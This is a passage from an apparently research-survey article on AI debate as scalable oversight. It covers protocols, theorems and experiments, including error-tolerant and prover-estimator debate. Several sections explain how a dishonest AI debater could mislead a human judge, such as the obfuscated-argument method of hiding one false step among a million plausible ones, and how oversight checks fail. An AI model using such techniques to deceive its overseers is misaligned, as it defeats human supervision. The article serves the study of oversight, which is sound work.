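Testing a judge on random positions is a poor way to establish that it rarely makes mistakes. If it makes none in n random tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below one in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million rulings without a mistake. At one minute each, that is 2,500 years of full-time work, and somebody would need to know all the right answers. Training debaters to fool the judge is a better test, because it looks for the errors that dishonest debaters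 would exploit. But even if these debaters find no errors, a stronger debater could still succeed.

If the remedy is to find out which questions people judge badly, a judge could be good enough for some questions and not for others. For example, a person who reliably checks arithmetic may still be bad at judging whether a safety measure that worked last year will work next year.

### When the full computation is already wrong

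Irving has described debate as a way to speed up a large computation, in which people would follow every branch of the tree of arguments and answer every question at the ends. He splits the safety of debate into two questions:

1. Would the full computation be safe, including all the slightly altered versions of it that imperfect training might produce?
2. Does training for debate actually produce one of those versions?

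Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question no, before anyone has trained a debater.

In the million-step example, the full computation determines whether any argument exists that the judge would accept at every step. If the judge would accept even one false step, there may be such an argument for a false conclusion. Perfect debaters would then lead the judge to that conclusion, because the full computation outputs it. Improving the debaters or matching them more evenly doesn't help.

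Irving gives an example that affects AI developers directly. Many organisations plan to use debate or similar methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. Reviewers who share that optimism may accept the same weak step in many proposals. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

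### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Even if people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which, overseers might still be able to accept only arguments that would hold up despite those errors. In May 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They note that AISI's draft safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point.

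They assume that people give wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, where μ, a probability distribution over questions, determines how much each question counts. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob tries to refute her, and Bob gets an additional power:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, as measured by μ.
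3. Whenever the debate consults people on a marked question, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that remains valid no matter which ε-fraction of answers is wrong. This requirement is similar to the robustness that Chen and colleagues need for their protocols with a single AI system. It protects the judge from false conclusions that depend on a few human errors.

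The drawback is that Alice also loses many debates in which her conclusion is true. If her argument depends on all of its million steps, Bob only has to mark one to beat her. She needs an argument that still works when a few answers are wrong, such as one that draws on many separate pieces of evidence.

The choice of μ is harder. One option is the natural distribution, meaning the questions that people normally answer. It might be reasonable to assume that people are wrong about only 1 per cent of those. But trained debaters may ask very different questions, and nearly all of those questions could fall within that 1 per cent. The other option is the distribution that the trained debaters produce. Developers can observe it directly, but they have less reason to think that people are usually right about it. In the million-step example, people are wrong about 1 per cent of the steps but could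 be wrong about all the disputed ones.

A reader of the post raised a further objection, using the problem of deciding whether a computer program ever halts. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could mark every one of them. Similarly, if μ covers everything people get asked, questions about this bridge make up far less than 1 per cent of it, so Bob could mark them all. Alice could then never use people's answers about the bridge to show that it is safe.

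The protocol also needs a way to represent Bob's rule, which could be far too long to write out in a debate. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. To find out whether Bob marks a question, the judge asks Cliff and then resets him, so that earlier questions can't affect his answers. The judge also draws random questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. But Cliff must work out in advance where people will go wrong, which is difficult. Hilton and Irving would prefer to build Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but they don't know how, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question.

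Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without independently known answers. One reply was that developers could compare people's ordinary answers with those they give with more time, more expertise or a larger team, which are sometimes more accurate. Another was to raise ε until the method stops making progress, then lower it slightly. This would show how much error developers could allow for while still making progress, but people's true error rate could be higher.

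### Including human slips in the guarantee

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put the reviewer's mistakes into the theorem itself. Their setting has one AI system and no opposing debater. A person checks a claim by asking the system for details and testing them, and the theorem uses two separate numbers:

- q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries out the check correctly.
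- c is a lower bound on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

If a check would expose a false claim with probability at least c, and the person then makes a mistake with probability at most q, the person catches the claim with probability at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check divides the score by 1 − c(1 − q), and a single failure ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim only once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ.

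If a claim is false, the score can't grow on average, whatever the AI system says. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then implies that the probability of the score ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This holds even if the person chooses each question in response to earlier answers.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a conference schedule. The AI system claims that the schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If there are 100 requirements and one clash, a random check has a 1/100 chance of finding it, so q is 0.99. Suppose the organiser gets 90 per cent of checks right and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad schedule. Each pass multiplies the score by about 1.009, so the organiser needs 332 passes in a row to reach 20. Checking all 100 requirements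 twice takes 200 checks and would miss a clash at most 1 per cent of the time.

The long review can also reject good schedules, because any slip by the organiser can end it. The theorem guarantees only that a true claim is accepted with a probability of at least cⁿ, where n is the number of checks, even if the AI system always answers properly. With c = 0.9 and 332 checks, this minimum is less than one in 10¹⁵. The real chance may be much higher, since a careless check can still pass. To guarantee that a good schedule is accepted 90 per cent of the time, the organiser could make only about one slip in 2,800 checks.

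An opposing debater would help a great deal here. Bob could name the clash, and the organiser could check that pair of sessions twice. Since c is 0.9, the chance that the organiser misses the clash both times is at most 1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues use matrix arithmetic to show that several small checks can still be better than one large one. A person can check a matrix product by redoing the whole multiplication, which exposes any error if the person makes no slips. Or the person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This test is much shorter, but a wrong product passes it up to half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person would do the full multiplication correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, so a wrong product could get through 6.2 per cent of the time, which is above their 5 per cent limit. With five of the short tests, the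 bound falls to 3.3 per cent, and the person still accepts a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. The comparison depends on the assumed reliabilities, and if the full multiplication is somewhat easier than assumed, it meets the limit too.

The value of c has to hold for every check that could come up, after any conversation, including one in which an AI system gives accurate details in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues state that an average success rate across people or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. Systematic error damages this guarantee as much as it damages a debate. Suppose the organiser reads schedules correctly 99 per cent of the time but always takes 12 a.m. to mean noon. For a check that depends on a midnight session, c is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

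Zhang and colleagues allow people to be wrong, so their approach also requires a claim whose truth doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion, such as a claim that two sessions overlap. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, people can't be wrong because their answers determine which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every input, which would rule out many claims that a program has no back door. They haven't tested the protocol on people. Their simulations used a second language model as the reviewer, without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule, so nobody has yet measured c for a human reviewer.

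## Debaters who cannot play optimally

A debate is evidence about the whole tree of arguments only if the debaters choose their branch well, and premise 5 is that they do. In the prime-counting debate, where Alice claims one prime too many, Bob has to pick the half with the wrong count 20 times in a row. If he once picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on, and the judge will rule for her. If Bob picks correctly 99 per cent of the time, he wins 82 per cent of debates. At 95 per cent he wins 36 per cent, and if he tosses a coin in each round he wins about one in a million. Longer debates require more accurate play. Over 200 rounds, picking correctly 99 per cent of the time wins Bob only 13 per cent of debates.

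### What a verdict is worth without optimal play

Some alignment researchers say that without optimal play, debate reaches only NP. Irving and colleagues made the narrower claim that direct judging answers only NP questions, but the broader one is easy to justify. If Alice produces values that make a logical formula true, the judge can check them and reach the right verdict however badly anyone played. But if she produces a small circuit and claims that it matches a larger one on every input, and Bob fails to name an input on which they differ, the judge learns only that Bob found none. His failure is evidence for Alice's claim to the extent that he would have found such an input if there were one.

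Even within NP, the judge can rely only on yes-answers. If Alice can't produce values that make the formula true, there may be none, or she may have failed to find them.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski thinks the complexity analogy overstates debate's power from the first step. He treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that sometimes fails. Suppose Alice, an AI system, proposes a delivery route. The judge should add up the distances but approves any route she describes as "peaceful" or "democratic". A single statement from Alice doesn't get this judge to NP, because she will say whatever wins approval. Bob's objection prompts the judge to add up the distances, and Alice's reply guards against a bogus objection. In Demski's account, the later rounds correct errors, so the whole debate reaches NP and perhaps no further.

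Demski also finds the judge's role in the PSPACE argument strange. The judge has to accept a claim about an enormous computation until somebody refutes it, which is reasonable only if the judge assumes that at least one debater is honest. He would have the judge assess each claim on its merits, without assuming anything about the debaters' ability to justify it.

Rohin Shah replied that a judge who could say "I don't know" would still reach NP in one step. He added that people use the analogy to show how strongly a method amplifies the judge's ability, not to claim that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. After Demski explained the route example, Shah accepted that one step might not be enough for such a judge.

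They also disagreed about how to score a debate. Demski proposed that a debater should gain one point for a convincing refutation and lose two points for being convincingly refuted. A lie then helps a debater only if the opponent has less than a 50% chance of refuting it. But Shah pointed out that the same penalty can protect a liar. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob may concede because he expects her to answer his honest refutation with another convincing lie.

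Shah also argued that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome, because nothing in the game distinguishes truth from falsehood. Demski agreed that his case for the new scoring was weak. He still hoped that convincing rebuttals of true statements, even if they always exist, are harder to find than convincing rebuttals of false ones. This is close to the central claim of the 2018 paper, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Theorem 1 can't support either claim, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who find every move equally easy.

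### The argument from physical machines

Readers of Hubinger's work on complexity classes discussed an argument that would make premise 5 impossible to satisfy:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. Optimal debaters would solve problems outside P.
3. Therefore nobody can build optimal debaters.
4. Existing arguments for the safety of debate are about optimal debaters.
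5. Therefore those arguments don't establish that the debaters we can build would be safe.

Step 2 assumes that PSPACE is larger than P. Taken literally, Step 1 is false, because any laptop can finish running an exponential-time algorithm on a short input. A more defensible version is that no machine we can build will solve every instance of a PSPACE-complete problem, however long the input. This rules out debaters who play perfectly on all questions, but it allows perfect play on some. For example, a computer can already play checkers from the opening position without losing.

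Another reply is that P in Theorem 1 is only a stand-in for what the judge can do alone. Step 1 then becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't solve. This is much less plausible, since AlphaZero already finds Go moves that weaker players can't evaluate.

Someone who prefers the literal reading can answer that machines give people at most a polynomial speed-up. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses the extended Church–Turing thesis, which supports this answer. It holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, the version that people can follow is at most polynomially longer. But a polynomial gap can be very large. If the AI system takes a million steps and the version for people takes the square of that, people would have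 to follow a trillion steps, and a gap of this kind could account for all of the overseer's difficulty.

The most persuasive reply accepts this conclusion but disputes its importance. Engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy under ideal conditions, even though those conditions never hold in practice. Similarly, a proof about optimal debaters can show that the rules of debate reward the right thing. Hubinger agreed that results about optimal play need not carry over to real models, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that hold when models play suboptimally.

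Step 4 describes the arguments that existed at the time, so new theorems can make it obsolete. Doubly-efficient debate partly did so, because its honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to answer the question. But that protocol requires Alice to write out every step in a form that people could check. When that argument is too long to write out, the honest debater can lose even on a question that both debaters can easily answer.

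### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how this happens, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large secret primes. A quick computer test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer.

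Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it had factors, one of them would be no greater than its square root, which is below 2¹⁰²⁴. She splits the numbers up to the square root into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. Picking the right half in every round would amount to finding the factor, which he can't do, so he has to guess. After about 1,024 rounds, his chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. The judge divides RSA-2048 by the one number that remains, almost certainly gets a remainder, and rules for Alice.

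Theorem 1 is still true here, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would know the factors and win. But a debate between any debaters we could build would end in the wrong verdict, even though both know the right answer. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a false argument has so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real judge, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about how general the method is. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true as far as either debater can tell, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is, so exactly one of them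 is false, but Bob can't tell which.

Alice can then defend "A" by picking another uncertain statement, B, and asserting "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". If A is true, both are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. She can split "if A, then F" in the same way, which leaves four assertions, one of them false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 assertions. Only one is false, and each looks almost certain.

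In practice Alice would choose statements that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano's method is to pick a sub-claim that an honest debater might make, and that is probably true if Alice's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. They reported that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, such as how a ball on a string behaves, and that these arguments looked no different from honest ones.

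The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one honest argument about physics, Barnes and Christiano had around 30 nodes after expanding less than half the tree, and the largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence. To favour the honest side there, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

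They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is like NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking a proof and may err with small probability. The debaters therefore have to be able to produce the whole argument, so the limit is close to the "only NP" in the summary. The PSPACE result had suggested that a debate could settle a question by examining a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write down.

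Barnes and Christiano allowed one exception. A judge can trust a large argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong, because a random check would then have a fair chance of finding one.

### Intuition as a second black box

An AI system may learn from data to answer questions quickly without being able to give a short explanation that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents this with two oracles, one for human judgement, as before, and one for the debaters' learned intuition. The second can answer every question the first can, and more. Both can also answer "I don't know".

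The model assumes that a program can translate each answer from the second oracle into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Suppose that an AI system solves a problem with a million uses of intuition, and that each of them takes a million steps to translate. A full record for people would have a trillion steps. A debate in two stages appears to avoid this cost:

1. Alice writes down her million steps, including what her intuition answered at each one.
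2. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice translates that step into a million steps that people can judge.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it.

Alice has written two million steps instead of a trillion, and with more stages she would write even fewer. The debate works if Bob can tell by intuition which step is wrong. But Alice can choose a method whose questions can't be answered by intuition, and write "yes" or "no" where the honest entry is "I don't know". In the factoring example, the debaters can't tell by intuition whether a given range contains a factor. If exactly one of Alice's entries is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob has to translate all of them to find out.

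The post also considers a fix in which Bob shows that Alice doesn't know the answers she claims to know. He multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether some range contains a factor of the product. If she says no and he reveals a factor in that range, he has proved that she claimed knowledge she didn't have. This requires that Bob can easily make problems whose answers he knows, and that Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

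Bob can't always do this with cryptographic hash functions, which scramble any input into a string that looks random. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given string, he can pick an input and scramble it. But if the problem is to find an addition to a given text that makes the scrambled result meet a fixed target, as in the puzzles that secure some digital currencies, Bob has no easier way to make a solved example than to solve the puzzle. A reader also asked why the copy of Alice couldn't answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against her only if Bob's problem was known to be about as hard as the original, and nobody knew how to express that condition in a useful way.

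### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, and it is then Alice's job to find a mistake in his probabilities:

1. Alice gives her answer to the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
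2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. Alice gains points if these probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

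Alice also starts with some points if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's initial probability. Bob has run a primality test on RSA-2048, so if Alice claims that it is prime, he puts the probability at almost zero and she can expect to start with almost no points. Suppose she then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob thinks each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true.

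Alice can gain points on average only if she knows something that Bob's estimates leave out. Suppose the judge could check a range at once, and Alice says that Bob's estimate of 90 per cent for that range is too low. Nine times in ten she would gain 0.1, and one time in ten she would lose 0.9, so on average she would gain nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was, and she doesn't. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because Bob isn't penalised for what neither debater knows.

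The general theorem uses the same idea. For any strategy Alice follows, some Bob with not much more computing power than she has can produce probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The proof builds this Bob by adjusting his probabilities step by step until Alice can no longer exploit them.

An honest Alice must also be able to beat a Bob who assigns unfairly low probabilities to her true claims. The points at stake grow each round, and the debate ends with a human judgement. Bob's estimates or the human judgement must eventually reflect the truth, and Alice then gains more than she has lost. This works if she knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that depends on all of its 1,000 sub-claims has a ρ of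 1,000.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's answer even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true answers from false ones when the argument is unstable. They also limit the theorem to questions where a correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check step by step. The main theorem in an earlier version had an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who found and fixed the error became co-authors.

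The guarantee is hard to meet in practice. If ρ is 4, the debate has three levels of sub-claims, and the developers want Alice to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, the theorem requires her to know the answers to all but one in 25,600 questions and her argument to be stable for the same proportion. The bound on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The protocol therefore suits arguments that Alice can break into a few parts at a time.

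### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, without estimating probabilities or knowing which sub-claims are false.

Suppose the judge will accept Alice's claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than 1 in 4.

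Now suppose Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One false paper among the 50 would reverse the conclusion, so a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error. Under the new protocol, Bob can point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately, even if all 50 papers are sound.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. It is the smallest total weight that can be assigned to the sub-claims, with no negative weights, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, changing the conclusion takes 17 reversals, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, one reversal is enough, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and the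 total is 50. Fractional block sensitivity is equivalent to the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

The weights also tell Bob how to choose. If he picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, and the total is at most ρ, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ whenever Alice's conclusion is false. The protocol repeats this at each level:

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim.
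2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and the debate continues with that one.
4. After d levels, the judge checks the sub-claim that remains.

If each paper's soundness depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, the debate has three levels and the argument has 99³ = 970,299 paths. With a limit of 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 293 times raises that chance to at least 99 per cent and requires at most 293 rulings from the judge.

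The savings depend on how large a majority Alice can claim. The table assumes that she claims the same number out of 99 at all three levels and that as few of her sub-claims as possible are false.

| Sub-claims that Alice says are true | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Sensitivity | Debates needed to catch her 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 77 |
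| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

With the limit at 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. If 60 papers support her and she has no better argument, she loses even though her claim is true. The developers could raise the limit, but they would then need more debates. The protocol saves nothing on a contract that is acceptable only if every clause is, because the sensitivity equals the number of clauses. The single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues has the same problem. Li and colleagues show that bounded sensitivity generalises the robustness condition that this single-prover protocol uses at a single step.

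### From average to worst case

Li and colleagues' protocol improves on prover-estimator debate by giving a worst-case guarantee. On any question, if Alice gives a false answer, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge only on average over some distribution of questions. Even if it guarantees that Alice is right on 99 per cent of questions, her errors might include every question about back doors.

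The protocols also differ in what they assume about the opponent. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that can counter it, but his strategy may be useless if she uses a different one. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. Bob calculates the same weights whatever Alice does. Alice always wins if she is honest and has a suitable argument, and otherwise she risks losing.

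These properties make premise 5 much easier to satisfy. Theorem 1 requires Bob to identify the false sub-claim every time. Here he only has to solve a small optimisation problem and then choose at random, which ordinary software can do.

But Alice still has to be very accurate. A lying Alice may lose only 1 debate in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Suppose an honest Alice gets 1 per cent of the final sub-claims wrong and so loses 1 per cent of her debates. If a single loss in 293 debates were enough to reject her answer, it would be rejected about 95 per cent of the time. If the developers allowed some losses, they would need thousands of debates to reliably tell a loss rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.6 per cent.

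### Why black-box judgement allows nothing better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, show it Alice's entire tree of sub-claims, and let it ask m questions of human judgement. Every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two branches end in the same question.

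For any such checker, there is a second version of human judgement that differs from the first on a few of the questions at the ends of the branches. The conclusion is true under one version and false under the other. The checker can notice the difference only if it asks one of the questions where the two versions disagree, and with m questions the probability of that is at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 99 per cent of the time under both versions, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 questions, compared with the 293 debates of the protocol. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρᵈ, so no such checker can improve on the protocol by more than a constant factor.

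The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the questions that people answer, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but Bob may have to work through all 970,299 branches to find it. The bound limits the debaters' work, which obfuscated arguments rely on.

It also assumes that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask, and that answers to some questions reveal nothing about the others. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption. They doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE can be adapted to human judgement, but think that a milder relaxation might work. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an ability their own protocol leaves unused.

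### Whether training finds such play

These theorems all show that certain strategies exist, but developers would have to find them through training. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would find something close to an equilibrium and stay there. They described one way this could fail, in which the debaters learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy that appears. Demski's scoring raises a related difficulty. If honest debaters concede as soon as they are beaten, debates are short and give them little practice at refuting lies that might come up later.

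Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy. That is plausible, since neither debater has to keep adapting to the other, but a dominant strategy can still be hard to learn. In the example, Alice wins 63 of 64 debates when she lies and all 64 when she is honest, so honesty adds little to her expected reward in a single debate. Honest play also requires her to find a stable argument and answer its sub-claims correctly, and no theorem shows that a network trained this way will learn to do so.

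Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a test for prover-estimator debate. If Alice can't find stable arguments whose sub-claims she can answer, her average reward at equilibrium falls below a known threshold, so developers could use her reward to check whether training had succeeded. But the test depends on Bob having learned the best response to her. A dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward against a badly trained Bob, so a high reward alone would not show that training had succeeded.

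## Experiments with real judges

Researchers have tested debate on pictures, short stories, programs, mathematics and popular beliefs, with people or AI models as judges. Nearly all of these experiments measure whether debate makes the judge more accurate. But a judge can improve for many reasons, and Theorem 1 concerns only one. In the theorem, the judge can see the whole question but doesn't have enough time to work out the answer. The debaters narrow their dispute to one step that the judge can check, and that check settles the question.

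To test this mechanism, an experiment needs a judge who has all the facts but too little time, a debate that narrows to one step, and debaters skilled enough to steer the debate to the right step. Each of the main experiments so far lacks at least one of these.

### Pixels and quotations

In the 2018 digit game, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when the judge saw six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent when it saw four. Irving and colleagues meant the game as a small model of questions whose evidence is too large to show a judge, such as whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory in cosmology. The debaters saw the whole image, and a judge that saw it too would have needed no help. In a later version of the game, a network of the same design as the judge got 99.2 per cent of digits right from full images.

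That version, in the post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compares debate with consultancy, which the 2018 experiment did not do. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells, and a computer search found the best cells for the consultant or debaters to reveal.

The first judge had trained only on random cells. As the consultant got better at choosing cells, the judge's accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 percentage points on the six sets of images. With debate, accuracy held roughly steady, but it was never more than 2.9 points above that of a method with no debaters, which averages the judge's verdicts over random selections of cells. When the judge trained on the games it had to judge, debate lost its lead over consultancy. On digits, with a judge who knew which answer the agent was defending, consultancy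 scored 94.4 per cent and the best debate 94.1.

The post concludes that the opponent mostly keeps the other agent away from the rare selections that fool the judge. This effect is useful, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Four-turn debates also did worse than two-turn debates in almost every case, although extra turns add power in the theory.

The next studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for competing answers in one or two turns, and found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues allowed longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges hadn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. They answered 84 per cent of questions correctly after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which one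 consultant defended an answer that was wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in these consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories the judges hadn't read. Human judges got 60 per cent of the questions right without help and 88 per cent with a debate, while model judges got 48 and 76 per cent right. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

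That contrast between debate and consultancy was partly due to a gullible judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge sided with the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. The follow-up paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only method in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate. An earlier progress report, *NYU debate training update*, had found the same improvement in baselines without debate's distinctive features, so the difference between debate and other methods depends on the details of the set-up.

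### Knowing more and reasoning better

In the QuALITY studies, the debaters know more than the judge because they have read the story, whereas Theorem 1 is about debaters who reason better than the judge about facts that both can see.

A judge who hasn't read a story can only guess whether its butler had a key to the cellar, but could answer after half an hour with the story. By contrast, the question of how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰ includes all the information needed to answer it, but no judge can do the computation.

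A quotation that settles the question about the butler corresponds to the single statement x in the definition of NP. If the quotation is misleading, the other debater can quote the next sentence, which makes two statements. Success on such questions is therefore evidence about the first few rows of the table from P to PSPACE, but it doesn't show that a long debate can settle a long computation.

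Researchers had good reasons for this substitution. Hiding the story creates a gap between debater and judge whose size is easy to control, and the experimenters know the right answers. When the work began, no available model could reason much better than a careful person. The gap is also realistic, since overseers often don't have time to read everything. But results from a gap in information may not carry over to a gap in reasoning ability, and the image post gives an argument that they shouldn't. A judge with unlimited computing power who sees only a few cells could work out what each debater would argue. Arguments therefore help only a judge who is short of computation, and they add little in an experiment that hides evidence from a capable judge.

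Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models in place of human judges. The tasks included reading with the text hidden from the judge, as well as mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the text was hidden, but results were mixed on the tasks with nothing hidden. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer, but this design makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

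In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues varied the strength of the judge and the debaters on questions about common misconceptions. The judge did better as its own general ability rose, while the debaters' success stayed flat as they got stronger. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues hoped that once judges passed some threshold, only the debaters' capacity would matter, but these judges were still below any such threshold.

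Many of the experiments also don't narrow the debate to a single disputed point. In the design that *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, the debate is one continuous conversation, and the judge weighs all of it. Its designers expected this to make the process less brittle, but they also expected some questions to take enormous effort to resolve, and perhaps to be impossible. Those would include the questions where, according to the theorem, debate should help most.

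### One critique on code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competition problem or solved a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test, which requires inferring a rule from examples. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, saw the task, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

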